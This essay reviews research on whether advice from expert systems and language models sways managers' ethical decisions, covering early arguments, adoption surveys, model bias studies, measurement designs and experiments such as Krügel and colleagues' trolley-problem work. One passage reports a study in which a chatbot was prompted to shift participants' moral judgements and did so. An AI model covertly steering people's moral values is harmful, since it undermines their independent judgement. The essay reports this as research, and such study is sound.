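# Does advice from an expert system change ethical decisions when a manager has the final say?

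## What does it mean for a system to advise and a manager to decide?

An advisory system is a computer program whose output a person may accept or reject. Organisations use such systems in hiring, lending, medicine and the supervision of staff, and they usually leave the decision to a human. For example, a recruiter may have one vacancy for an electrician and two licensed applicants. Applicant A has five years' experience, and applicant B has nine, with an eighteen-month gap in the middle. The software recommends A. The recruiter can choose B instead, and she is responsible if her choice turns out to be unfair.

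A manager has final authority when she has the right and duty to make the decision, whatever the system recommends. Many organisations treat this authority as the ethical safeguard, and the European Union's AI Act writes human oversight into law. How well the safeguard works depends partly on whether a recommendation changes what people think is right, or what they do, when they are free to refuse it.

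*Advice from artificial intelligence* (Baines, Dalal and colleagues, 2024) defines advice as communication about a future action, with an actual or apparent intent to guide the person who will take it. Because the intent need only be apparent, software can give advice without having intentions. The paper also distinguishes advisory systems from programs that act alone and from programs that act unless a human overseer steps in. The recruiter's software would be of the last kind if it sent A an offer at five o'clock unless somebody objected, whereas with an advisory system nobody gets the job until the recruiter acts.

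### From written rules to language models

An expert system is a program that applies stored knowledge and rules to a case and returns a conclusion or recommendation. In the 1980s and 1990s people usually wrote the rules by hand. The rules and facts sit in a knowledge base, and a second component, the inference engine, applies them to the case. A very small expert system for the electrician's job might hold three rules:

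- IF the applicant holds the licence AND has at least three years' experience, THEN the applicant is qualified.
- IF the applicant has a gap of more than twelve months between jobs, THEN the applicant is a retention risk.
- IF the applicant is qualified AND is not a retention risk, THEN recommend an offer.

The inference engine compares the facts about an applicant with the IF part of each rule, adds any conclusion to the facts, and repeats until no further rule applies. It finds applicant A qualified and free of risk, so the system recommends an offer. B has longer experience and is also qualified, but the gap triggers the retention rule, so B gets no recommendation. Anyone can trace that result to the rule that produced it and see that the rule contains a value judgement. Somebody decided that a long gap should count against applicants, and this will most affect those who left work to look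 after a child or a sick parent.

Rules of this kind suited medical diagnosis better than management, where people seldom work from a written body of knowledge, but Fahim (2018), in *Improving administrative decisions through expert systems*, still presented them as decision support for public administrators. Statistical systems fill the same role by finding features that were associated with success among past applicants and using them to score new ones. Such a system can penalize career gaps even if nobody wrote a rule to do so.

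A language model takes the two CVs and a question in ordinary words and returns a recommendation with reasons. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, contrasts this with a prediction, which gives the manager more information but leaves open what to do. A language model's output often looks more like a memo from a colleague who has already thought the matter through.

### Khalil's case for advice only

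In *Artificial decision-making and artificial ethics* (1993), Omar Khalil, a lecturer in information systems, made an early case for restricting expert systems to advice. He began by noting that an expert system depends on its information, inferential rules and decision criteria, any of which may be faulty. In the recruiter's case, the employment dates could be wrong, the retention rule could be unfair, or expected length of stay could be a poor basis for choosing an electrician.

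Khalil then gave three reasons for ethical concern. Expert systems lack human intelligence, so the program above cannot ask B what the gap was for. They lack emotions and values, so the program cannot take into account that it would be harsh to punish someone for nursing a parent. They may also carry bias that a designer put in on purpose or by accident. He concluded that artificial ethics looked like science fiction, that organisations should use expert systems only as advisers, and that managers should not absolve themselves of legal and ethical responsibility for their decisions.

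The premise about intelligence has held up worst, because a current language model can ask about the gap and write a competent paragraph on whether counting it is fair. The premise about bias has held up much better.

But Khalil's conclusion also assumes, without testing it, that advice leaves the manager's judgement intact enough to catch the system's mistakes. Suppose the retention rule is biased. Keeping the program in an advisory role protects B only if the recruiter notices the fault and rejects the recommendation, and for that she needs a view of the two applicants that the recommendation hasn't already influenced. If seeing A's name at the top of the screen makes A look like the better candidate, her decision will carry the system's bias even though she made it herself. Khalil's warning about responsibility suggests that he saw the temptation to rely on the machine, but it isn't evidence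 of how people respond to such a warning.

Park describes a similar worry using a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. Formal authority is the official right to decide, while real authority goes to whoever controls the information and the initiative. A system that draws up the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even though the manager still approves the decision.

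Khalil's concerns later became research variables. Kilani and Haikal (2020), in *Exploitation of expert system in identifying organizational ethics through controlling decision making*, treated lack of human intelligence, lack of emotions, lack of values and accidental bias as characteristics of expert systems, and asked how such systems may influence ethical decisions in an organisation for better or worse. But all four variables describe the system, and we cannot tell from them what the manager would have decided without its advice.

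### Brenner's opposite hope

*A Computerised Business Ethics Expert System* (Brenner, 2007) proposes a program meant to change managers' judgement. The prototype asks eleven multiple-choice questions. Three concern the user's culture, employment and business environment. The other eight each represent an ethical principle. One asks whether the user would be comfortable if the local newspaper printed the decision, and another asks whether a committee of peers would find it acceptable. IF–THEN rules combine the answers into an overall evaluation with a percentage score, and the program flags the aspects of the plan that look questionable. The user can call up the reasoning behind each question.

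Brenner shared Khalil's fear that managers would hand their responsibility to the machine, but thought the question format addressed it because managers have to reflect in order to answer. The format also compensates for the program's lack of knowledge about the world, since the manager supplies knowledge of the situation and the computer combines it.

Brenner's way of checking whether the program worked was to compare its judgements with those of experts in business ethics. That would test the program's judgements, but not whether managers decide any better after using it, and Brenner reported no trial with managers. A manager might also dispute some of the program's rules. It is slightly more permissive when the user describes business conditions as difficult, although managers under pressure are arguably the ones who most need a second look. It also gives self-interest more weight for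 the self-employed.

Khalil and Brenner agree that the human should decide, but Brenner's program is worth having only if it influences people, while Khalil's safeguard is strongest if a faulty program does not influence them. The same disagreement has carried over to language models. Broestl, Lange and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Intra-firm LLM Alignment Strategies in Business Contexts* that the assistants firms now use have embedded perspectives that influence decisions and organisational culture, and that firms should therefore set these perspectives intentionally.

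### Where advice can enter a decision

Psychologists often divide an ethical decision into four stages, following James Rest's work in the 1980s. A person notices that a situation raises an ethical issue, judges which option is right, forms an intention to do it, and acts. An ethical judgement is the person's view of which option is right or acceptable. An ethical decision is the option the person chooses, which can differ from that judgement. For example, the recruiter may think B is the fairer choice and still appoint A because her director likes the software.

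Advice can affect what a manager notices. Brenner distinguished business people who fail to recognise the ethical side of a decision from those who recognise it and ignore it, and meant the program chiefly for the first group. A system can also hide the ethical side of a decision. Park lists sorting incoming cases and summarising long material among the jobs that firms give to language models, and both happen before the manager sees the case. If a summary reduces B's history to the words "retention risk", the recruiter may never learn that there was anything to weigh.

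Advice can most obviously affect judging, because a recommendation names an option and often comes with an argument for it. The recruiter may find the argument good, or she may simply take the recommendation as a sign that A is better.

At the stage of intention, advice can influence a recruiter without changing her mind about what is right. A recruiter who wanted A for a bad reason can use a recommendation of A as an excuse, and a nervous recruiter who already thought B deserved the job might find the courage to appoint B if the system recommends it. At the stage of action, much depends on how the advice appears on screen. If agreeing takes one click and an override (a decision that departs from the recommendation) requires a written justification, a tired recruiter may accept advice she believes to be wrong.

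### What managers use now, and how the advice varies

Software already plays a part in many managers' decisions. Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025) surveyed 6,047 mid-level managers by telephone about algorithmic management, the use of software to automate or support tasks such as instructing, monitoring and evaluating staff. Adoption was 90 per cent in the United States, 79 per cent on average in the European countries surveyed, and 40 per cent in Japan. Sixty per cent of managers said the tools improved their decisions, and 28 per cent were concerned about unclear accountability. Tools that evaluate staff are very common only in the United States, according to the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces*.

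The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), concluded that most current applications assist human managers rather than fully automate their decisions. It also showed that estimates of how common algorithmic management is vary greatly between surveys. In one survey, 42.3 per cent of EU workers were affected by it, while in another an estimated 14.5 per cent of firms used it.

The polling company Gallup found in late 2025 that 55 per cent of American managers used AI tools of any kind, however rarely, according to *Employee-leader AI use gap persists* in Becker's Hospital Review. In February 2026, Gallup found that 52 per cent of managers in organisations that provide AI tools used AI at least a few times a week.

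Much more dramatic figures come from Resume Builder, a company that sells help with CVs. *How Your Choice of AI Shapes Your Decisions*, a 2026 article in the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge, repeats them: 94 per cent of managers use AI to assess the people who report to them, and one in five of these managers let it make final decisions with no human review. If barely more than half of managers use AI for anything, 94 per cent cannot be a share of all managers. It may be a share of those who already used AI. The one-in-five figure should be read with the same caution, but any managers who do let AI decide without review have formal authority over the decision and don't exercise it.

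The INSEAD researchers' own test is more informative. They gave eight leading language models variants of one dilemma, in which a colleague in a responsible job shows signs of possible impairment. The variants differed in setting (from hospitals and aviation to finance and law), risk, evidence and duty to report. Each model had to choose between handling the matter informally and escalating it through official channels.

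Mistral never recommended escalation in the main test, even where patients or passengers might be in danger. Gemini moved sharply towards formal intervention as the risk rose. DeepSeek's answers focused on liability and fitness for duty, and ChatGPT's on organisational policy. Physical danger affected the recommendations far more than rules did. Once the researchers had fixed the level of risk, adding an explicit duty to report made no material difference. Mistral also switched from informal handling to immediate escalation in a high-stakes aviation case when its "thinking" mode was on. Two managers with the same worry about the same colleague could therefore get opposite advice because their employers had bought different software, though the size of the gaps is hard to judge because INSEAD Knowledge prints no escalation rates for the individual models.

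Some of this variation comes from the vendor's training. Park compared versions of Llama, an open model from Meta, before and after alignment, the training that fits a model to values such as honesty and harm avoidance. The aligned version was much less able to change its recommendation when the context gave a legitimate reason to, and it ranked stakeholders' interests differently. Park also calculated how much harder a default is to shift as it gets stronger. If a model favours an option with probability *p* under neutral wording, it must depart from its default behaviour by at least ½ ln(½ / *p*) + ½ ln(½ / (1 − *p*)) nats, a unit of information, to reach even odds. This minimum is 0.51 at *p* = 0.90 and 1.61 at *p* = 0.99. Rewording the question does not increase the departure that the vendor's training allows the manager to obtain.

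Language models can also share biases. In the first of four studies in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) put 22 dilemmas to language models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. In moral dilemmas, they showed a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing. Two further studies, with 474 and 491 participants, found the same omission bias. They also found that most models leaned towards answering "no", so their advice flipped with the wording of the question. A recruiter might ask such a model whether to reject B and read "no", then ask whether to keep B in the running and read "no" again.

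Chatbot training is the likely source of both biases. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that, in the fourth study, the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had both biases and a version without chatbot training had neither.

Those models are now old, but later work suggests that the problem persists in a different form. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of each of 218 dilemmas, so that doing nothing led to opposite outcomes. A model that recommends letting surgery go ahead if it is already scheduled, but recommends against scheduling it if it is not, favours inaction regardless of whether the patient has surgery. Across eight models, the share of dilemmas in which a model chose inaction in both versions ranged from 6 to 55 per cent. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest share but the highest rate of the reverse fault,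 recommending intervention in both versions 23 per cent of the time.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten newer models and found that the form of the question still affected their answers, in ways that differed between models. Free-text answers were more consistent. When the models stated a decision in their own words, two other models classified those statements the same way 99.3 per cent of the time, and the decisions agreed well with the tested models' ratings on numerical scales. A manager who asks an open question probably gets more consistent advice than one who asks for a yes or no.

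Consistent advice can still be worded more confidently than the case justifies. Sarah Hubbard, David Kidd and Andrei Stupu gave four models difficult ethical trade-offs. Harvard's Ash Center reported in 2026 that the models' answers described inner conflict and then decisively favored one side.

No one in these tests received the advice and then had to make a decision. Maier told Dolan that his team had measured biases in the models' recommendations, but that it was still unclear how much those biases affect people's judgement in practice.

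## How could one show that advice changed an ethical decision?

Counting how often a manager agrees with a biased recommendation doesn't show whether it affected her decision. Suppose the recruiter's software has recommended someone for each of her last 100 vacancies, and she appointed that person 85 times. Both choices were based on the same CVs, so she might have picked the same 85 people without the software. Disagreement doesn't show that the software had no effect, either. In the other 15 cases, the recommendation may have weakened her preference for the person she appointed, or annoyed her into choosing somebody else.

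The influence of advice is the difference between what a person decides with it and what the same person would have decided with other advice or none. Nobody can observe that second, counterfactual decision, because the recruiter fills the electrician's job only once, with one recommendation on her screen. Asking her what she would have done doesn't solve the problem, because people tend to underestimate how much advice influences them. Researchers therefore need a substitute for the counterfactual decision.

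One stand-in for the recruiter's decision without advice is the choice she would have written down before seeing the recommendation. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person goes with the system's recommendation when it differs from their own choice. Suppose the recruiter's final choice matched the software's in 85 of 100 cases, and in 80 of those her first choice had already matched. She therefore switched to the software's choice in 5 of the 20 cases where they first differed, so her agreement rate is 85 per cent but her reliance is only 25 per cent. Reliance is undefined for cases where the two agreed from the start.

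Agreement with advice is stronger evidence of influence when few people would give the advised answer unprompted. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) adapted Solomon Asch's classic experiments, in which people heard a group give an obviously wrong answer before giving their own. The 165 participants faced moral dilemmas and saw answers that contradicted generally accepted norms. These answers came from a human majority, an AI model that answered briefly, or an AI model that also explained its answer. A participant who agreed with such an answer was probably influenced, but one can't tell how many were influenced without knowing how many would have given that answer anyway.

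### Varying the advice at random

A researcher can give 200 recruiters the same two CVs and toss a coin for each recruiter to decide whether the software recommends candidate A or candidate B. Because chance determines who sees which recommendation, the two groups should be alike on average in experience, values and liking for software. If their choices differ by more than chance would produce, the advice caused the difference. The experiment shows the average influence of the advice but doesn't identify which recruiters it influenced.

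Suppose 70 per cent of the recruiters advised to appoint A do so, against 45 per cent of those advised to appoint B. The difference of 25 percentage points is the usual measure of influence for a choice between two options. It is a net figure, because some recruiters may do the opposite of what the software recommends, and they cancel out some of those who follow it. The same result fits quite different groups of people:

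| How recruiters respond | Share if nobody defies the advice | Share if one in ten defies it |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint A whatever the advice | 45% | 35% |
| Appoint B whatever the advice | 30% | 20% |
| Follow the advice | 25% | 35% |
| Do the opposite of the advice | 0% | 10% |

In both columns, 70 per cent of recruiters appoint A when advised to and 45 per cent do so when advised against it. But the advice determines the choice of 25 per cent of recruiters in one column and 45 per cent in the other. The 25-point difference in appointment rates is therefore the minimum share of recruiters whose choice depends on the advice. Even if the difference were zero, the advice could have swayed many recruiters in opposite directions.

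Comparing advice for A with advice for B also doesn't show what people would have chosen without advice. If a third group gets no recommendation and 65 per cent of it appoints A, then advice for A raised that share by only 5 percentage points, while advice for B lowered it by 20. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) included such a group. Participants chose between a selfish and a prosocial option after reading advice from a human, advice from the language model GPT-4, or no advice. The researchers gave GPT-4 instructions comparable to those for the human advisers. Including both sources lets researchers separate the effect of getting advice from the effect of getting it from a machine.

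Comparing people given opposite recommendations isolates the effect of what the advice recommends better than comparing people given advice with people given none. People who read a recommendation spend longer on the case and may notice an ethical issue they would have missed, whichever option the recommendation favours. The comparison with no advice is the relevant one for measuring the effect of installing the software at all.

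### A first answer, advice and a second answer

Psychologists often study advice with a design called the judge-adviser system, which Sniezek and Buckley (1995) introduced in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. The "judge" is the person responsible for the decision. She usually gives a first answer alone, receives advice and then gives a final answer. In many of these experiments, as Treffenstädt (2017) points out in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, the adviser is only a series of numbers on a screen. This is a drawback for studying human advisers, who may take offence if ignored, but it suits the study of software that doesn't argue with the judge.

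When the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the weight of advice, which is how far the person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance between the advice and the first answer:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose the recruiter rates how acceptable it would be to reject B because of the career gap, from 0 (completely unacceptable) to 100 (completely acceptable). Her first rating is 30, the software's is 70, and her final rating is 45. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance she moved toward the software's rating, which is (45 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 15 / 40 = 0.375. A weight of 0 would mean that she kept her first rating, and a weight of 1 would mean that she adopted the software's.

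In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 students to date 15 historical events and then showed them other students' estimates. On average, the students moved 27 per cent of the way towards the estimate they saw (a weight of 0.27). A student who first dated the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905 and then saw the estimate 1830 would, at that rate, have moved to about 1885. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 48 per cent of the way towards advisers whose description suggested good advice and 32 per cent of the way towards those whose description suggested poor advice.

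The average weight people give to advice may not show how individuals use it. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, note that an average of 0.3 could mean that a person always moves 30 per cent of the way towards the advice, or that she ignores it 70 per cent of the time and adopts it completely otherwise. In their experiment, 89 people estimated the proportions of two colours in a display with a machine's help, and a simple averaging model fitted their behaviour best. The two patterns can lead to different ethical decisions. If the recruiter rejects B only when her rating passes 50, moving from 30 to 45 changes her judgement but leaves B in the running, while fully adopting the software's rating of 70 leads her to reject B.

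The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first answer, because the distance between them is zero. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* had this problem in 0.67 per cent of its observations and treated them as missing. Few cases are lost this way when people are guessing numbers, but in an office where the manager and software usually agree, excluding them would remove most of the data, including cases where the advice made a hesitant manager sure of her decision. The same study followed the common practice of changing negative weights to 0, which treats a person who moves away from the advice as having ignored it. This could be misleading if managers find some ethical advice offensive and react against it.

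The weight is harder to use for yes-or-no choices, because it can only be 0 or 1 and exists only for people who disagreed with the advice at first. Treffenstädt, citing Bonaccio and Dalal's 2006 review, *Advice taking and decision-making*, explains that researchers usually score a series of choices by the share of final decisions that match the advice. That score has the same problem as the recruiter's 85 appointments. Randomly assigning one of two directions of advice and comparing the choice rates avoids this problem.

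Asking people for an answer before they see the advice can change its effect, because they may want to defend what they have said. In several experiments covered by Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, people who had not made their own estimate ended up closer to the advice. But in five studies, Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, found that people who saw the advice first gave fewer answers close to it. The two findings may be compatible, because Kämmer and colleagues report that Rader's team explicitly asked people for an independent opinion after showing them the advice, which gave them a reason to move away from it. A manager who opens a file and finds the recommendation at the top has not committed herself to an answer or been asked for an independent one, so her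 weight of advice could differ from the laboratory figure in either direction.

People sometimes change their minds without any advice. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military cadets, found that the median rating of an option that would minimise deaths rose from 2 to 3 on a five-point scale after an adviser recommended it, but this before-and-after comparison alone cannot rule out that some cadets would have changed their ratings anyway. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) addressed this problem by having each of 53 participants discuss four moral scenarios with a chatbot prompted to shift their judgement and four with a control chatbot. Ratings moved in the intended direction, whether stricter or more lenient, after the persuasive conversations and did not change after the control conversations, a pattern that second thoughts alone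 could hardly produce.

### Cut-offs and rule changes in real records

Participants in experiments seldom have a real job at stake. Kämmer and colleagues found that 81.8 per cent of the 143 studies in their review used laboratory experiments, whose participants usually acted as private individuals with no position in an organisation. Studies inside organisations typically relied on professionals recalling when they had sought advice, which does not show what they would have done without it.

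Administrative records sometimes contain a better comparison. Suppose hiring software scores applicants from 0 to 100 and recommends an interview at 70 or above. Applicants with 69 and 70 points are almost identical, but only the second group gets the recommendation. If recruiters interview 40 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second, the recommendation probably caused the difference. Research on bail decisions in Kentucky uses such a cut-off. The comparison fails if something else also changes at 70 points, such as a place in a faster queue, or if recruiters can raise a favoured applicant's score to 70. Even when it works, it measures the recommendation's effect only for applicants near the cut-off, where recruiters probably have the weakest views of their own.

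Researchers can also compare decisions before and after a rule change, such as a firm requiring recruiters to consult the software from 1 March. A recession or a new head of personnel could also have changed hiring in March, so the comparison is more convincing if a similar office without the new rule shows no change. Hiring records show what managers did under real conditions but rarely what they thought was right, so researchers usually can't tell whether the software convinced a recruiter or she followed its advice against her better judgement.

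### Measuring influence without a right answer

Much of the research on AI advice is about error. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. One measure in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) is how often people switched when their first decision was wrong and the system's was right. To calculate it, a researcher must know which decision was right. That is possible when the decision is about a tumour or a faulty machine part, but reasonable people can disagree about whether nine years' experience with a gap is better than five without one.

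One can measure the influence of advice without knowing which decision was right. The difference between 70 and 45 per cent is 25 points whichever applicant deserved the job. For the same reason, the difference doesn't show that the software did any harm. If the software pointed out that B had spent the career gap caring for a parent, a recruiter who changed her mind may have decided better.

Researchers can still sometimes find a partial standard. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* used accepted norms, and a study of hiring could use discrimination law. Consistency could also serve as a standard. If recruiters treat the same two applicants differently because a coin toss changed the recommendation, an applicant's chances depend on something unrelated to merit. That is a reason for concern even if nobody can say which decisions were wrong.

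### How many managers would a study need?

A study can fail to find an effect because it is too small. Researchers often plan for 80 per cent power, which means an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, and 5 per cent significance, which means a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference where none exists. For two equal groups with true choice rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

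*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Suppose 20 per cent of managers reject B when the software recommends keeping it, and 34 per cent reject it when the software recommends rejecting it. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.3844 / 0.0196, or about 154 managers per group. If advice raises the rate only from 20 to 25 per cent, a difference roughly a third as large, the study needs about 1,090 managers per group, or seven times as many.

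Few studies can recruit 2,180 managers. With 50 per group, a study would have only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 20 and 34 per cent. Suppose such a study observes 10 rejections in one group and 12 in the other. The difference is 4 points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −12 to +20 points. This result is too imprecise to show that managers resist advice. Nor does it show that managers differ from the public, even if a large study of the public found an effect. Showing that requires a direct comparison of the two effects, which usually takes even more people.

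Small studies can also overstate the effect of advice. With 50 managers per group, an observed difference must reach about 17 percentage points to be significant. If the true effect is 14 points, every significant result in the right direction will overstate it. Asking each manager to decide several cases makes better use of a small sample, but the habits of 50 managers may not be typical, even if each decides 20 cases.

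### A trial with people in leadership roles

A recent trial at the University of Stavanger combined some of these designs. For *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment*, Rønning (2026) recruited people with at least a year of formal leadership responsibility and randomly assigned them to two groups. Each person worked through three cases. In the first, a seller asks about $5.2 million for a warehouse, although comparable sales suggest $4.44 million. In the second, a candidate passes a test for a rare level of skill, but the chance that he has it is only about 16 per cent. The treatment group answered each case, received helpful advice labelled as coming from AI, and could then revise their answers. The control group answered these two cases without advice.

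In the third case, a company has spent $90 million on a product that a competitor has already overtaken, and a full launch would cost another $10 million and probably lose money. Both groups gave a first answer and then received the same misleading advice, which was to launch to protect the money already spent. The main outcome is how far people moved towards or away from a full launch, with the three options coded 0, 1 and 2. Comparing the groups shows whether good advice in the past makes leaders more willing to follow bad advice now.

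Rønning's main analysis includes everyone, even those who chose the launch before seeing the advice and so could not move closer to it. Dropping them might make the two groups less alike, because the helpful advice in the earlier cases could have changed people's first answers in the third.

No group in the trial faces the third case without advice, so researchers cannot cleanly separate the effect of the misleading advice from participants' own second thoughts. The cases also concern valuation, probability and investment, where a researcher can specify a best answer in advance. The same sequence would work with an ethical case at the end, but calling the advice misleading would be harder to justify.

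Rønning planned for 200 eligible leaders but recruited 102, after extending the deadline because recruitment was slow. Of these, 53 were in the treatment group and 49 in the control group. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a leader ends up choosing the launch, groups of that size give 80 per cent power only for a very large difference, for example 20 against 45 per cent. The main outcome has more than two levels and may give somewhat more power. Rønning made no formal power calculation but committed in advance to treating a null result as insufficient evidence of an effect, not as evidence of no effect. The registry entry, last updated on 6 November 2026, lists the trial as completed and gives no results.

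## Does machine advice change what people judge to be right?

The most direct evidence comes from experiments with hypothetical dilemmas. Participants read about a dilemma, receive advice, and say what they would do or what they think is right. Because no real applicant gains or loses a job, researchers can randomly assign hundreds of people to receive opposite advice.

### A recruiter, her friend and a stranger

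Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022), in *Zombies in the Loop?*, had some participants play a recruiter choosing between two shortlisted candidates, a friend and a stranger. She thinks the stranger is better suited to the job but feels an obligation to her friend. An adviser tells her either that hiring the friend would be ethically acceptable or that it would be unacceptable. Other participants played a prosecutor choosing whether to raid a friend's firm or a stranger's, or a health official choosing whether a friend or a stranger should get the next place on a kidney waiting list.

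The first of the three studies analysed answers from 633 Americans in an online panel. About half read that the adviser was an algorithm imitating decisions based on the moral judgements of impartial people, and the rest read that it was an impartial human. All of them read that nobody would ever learn whether they had followed the advice. They then rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that they would decide in the stranger's favour. Average agreement was 12.75 points lower after advice from the algorithm that favouring the friend was acceptable than after advice that it was unacceptable. For the human adviser, the difference was 16.03 points.

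The researchers counted any answer below 50 as a decision for the friend. When the algorithm's advice was against favouring the friend, 20 per cent of participants did so, compared with 34 per cent when its advice was that this was acceptable. With the human adviser, the shares were 23 and 43 per cent. So the choice of at least 14 per cent of participants depended on the algorithm's advice, although most people would have chosen the same way whichever advice they got.

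The study was too small to settle whether the gap between 14 and 20 points means that people listen more to humans. On the slider, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the two effects runs from about 7 points in the algorithm's favour to about 13 points in the human's. The results are compatible with equal influence and also with the human adviser having considerably more.

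The advice seemed to have less effect on recruiters than on prosecutors and health officials, but this difference isn't reliable. Each combination of scenario, adviser and advice had only about 54 participants, and their answers varied widely. The margin of error for the algorithm's effect in a single scenario is therefore about 12 points either way, nearly as large as its average effect. In the second study, the advice swayed recruiters but made little difference in the kidney scenario.

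### Advice from an adviser people should doubt

Human oversight works only if people discount advice from sources they have reason to distrust. In the second study, 309 participants were told that nobody knew what the algorithm based its advice on. In the third, with 651 participants, the adviser was either an algorithm that imitated the judgements of convicted criminals or a convicted criminal. The table shows the share of participants who favoured the friend.

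| Adviser | Favouring the friend is "unacceptable" | Favouring the friend is "acceptable" | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial human | 23% | 43% | 20 |
| Algorithm imitating impartial humans | 20% | 34% | 14 |
| Algorithm with an unknown basis | 21% | 32% | 11 |
| Algorithm imitating convicted criminals | 15% | 36% | 21 |
| Convicted criminal | 28% | 27% | −1 |

The criminal's advice had no detectable influence, so participants did not simply follow whatever advice they saw. But they followed the algorithm that imitated criminals about as much as they followed an impartial human. The idea that criminals often know right from wrong but fail to act on it does not seem to justify this, because the criminal's own advice should then have carried some weight too.

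The comparison between the criminal and his algorithm is flawed because Krügel and colleagues ran the algorithm's part of the study first and the human's part afterwards, instead of assigning people to an adviser at random. About 63 per cent of the people advised by the criminal were men, compared with 40 per cent of those advised by the algorithm. Adjusting for sex, age and several attitudes barely changed the result. The flaw also does not undermine the 21-point effect of the algorithm's advice, because people were randomly assigned to receive the advice "acceptable" or "unacceptable". The evidence on the algorithm with an unknown basis is weaker. Its effect on the slider was clear, but the difference between 21 and 32 per cent narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.058).

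In all three studies, participants said what they would do, not what they thought was right. Those who rated themselves as more moral than others leaned more towards the stranger, so hiring the friend probably looked like the less moral choice to most participants. A recruiter who is told that hiring the friend is acceptable may change her mind about whether it is right. Or she may still think the stranger deserves the job, and treat the algorithm's answer as permission to do what she already wanted. The studies had no group without advice, so they also can't show whether "acceptable" encouraged people to help a friend or "unacceptable" held them back.

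### ChatGPT and the trolley problem

In a later experiment, the same team asked participants directly about right and wrong (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023, *The moral authority of ChatGPT*). The researchers first asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it. They kept three answers of each kind and, three weeks after ChatGPT's release in 2022, showed one to each participant alongside a version of the trolley problem.

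In the "switch" version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the "bridge" version, someone can stop it only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the stranger. Some participants read advice attributed to an AI-powered chatbot, and others read the same words attributed to a moral adviser.

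The advice changed what people judged to be right in both versions and under both labels. In the bridge version, it reversed the majority's judgement. ChatGPT's name made no noticeable difference to the advice's effect in the switch version but seemed to weaken it somewhat in the bridge version, where the difference just missed significance (p = 0.054).

These results come from 767 of the 1,851 participants, because the researchers kept only those who could say afterwards who the adviser was and which side the advice took. People who remember advice are probably more likely to have taken it seriously, so the effect on all 1,851 may have been smaller. A manager who clicks past a recommendation without reading it is more like the people the researchers excluded.

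The experiment also tested whether people notice the influence. Eighty per cent of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. They may have been right, because advice can have a large average effect by swaying a minority. So the researchers compared the judgements that participants in each advice group believed they would have made without advice. Suppose 60 of 100 people advised to sacrifice one person think the sacrifice is right, and only 40 of 100 people advised against it do. Because participants were assigned to groups at random, the two numbers should have been about the same without advice. If people knew how the advice had affected them, the judgements they believed they would have made without it should also be about the same in both groups.

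In both dilemmas and under both labels, people advised to make the sacrifice were more likely than people advised against it to believe they would have favoured it without the advice. At least some participants had therefore adopted an opinion from the advice and thought they had always held it.

Fewer participants, 67 per cent, thought that the others would have judged the same way without advice, and 79 per cent considered themselves more ethical than the others. The gap between what people said about themselves and about others was wider in the 2022 studies, where 21 to 26 per cent said they would have judged differently without the advice and 51 to 60 per cent said that most other participants would have. Krügel and colleagues took this as a sign that people underestimate how far advice sways them. But the algorithms' advice changed at least 11 to 21 per cent of choices in those studies,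 which is compatible with about a quarter of participants saying it changed theirs. The later analysis is much better evidence of self-deception, and it suggests that a firm can't find out whether its software sways managers by asking them.

### Does some advice work better than other advice?

*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, reports four online studies and adds the groups without advice that the earlier studies lacked. In the first two studies, each participant received advice only from an AI, only from a human, or not at all. In the first study, ChatGPT wrote both the advice labelled as AI and the advice labelled as human, with a short explanation for each recommendation.

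The first study had 1,168 participants, most of them students, and used nine dilemmas. Some involved sacrificing a person, while others were harmless, such as choosing between a train and a bus. The advice was either utilitarian, favouring the best overall results, or deontological, favouring a moral rule or duty. The second study gave 754 participants everyday conflicts between helping someone else and looking after themselves. Its human advice supposedly reflected the majority view in a survey.

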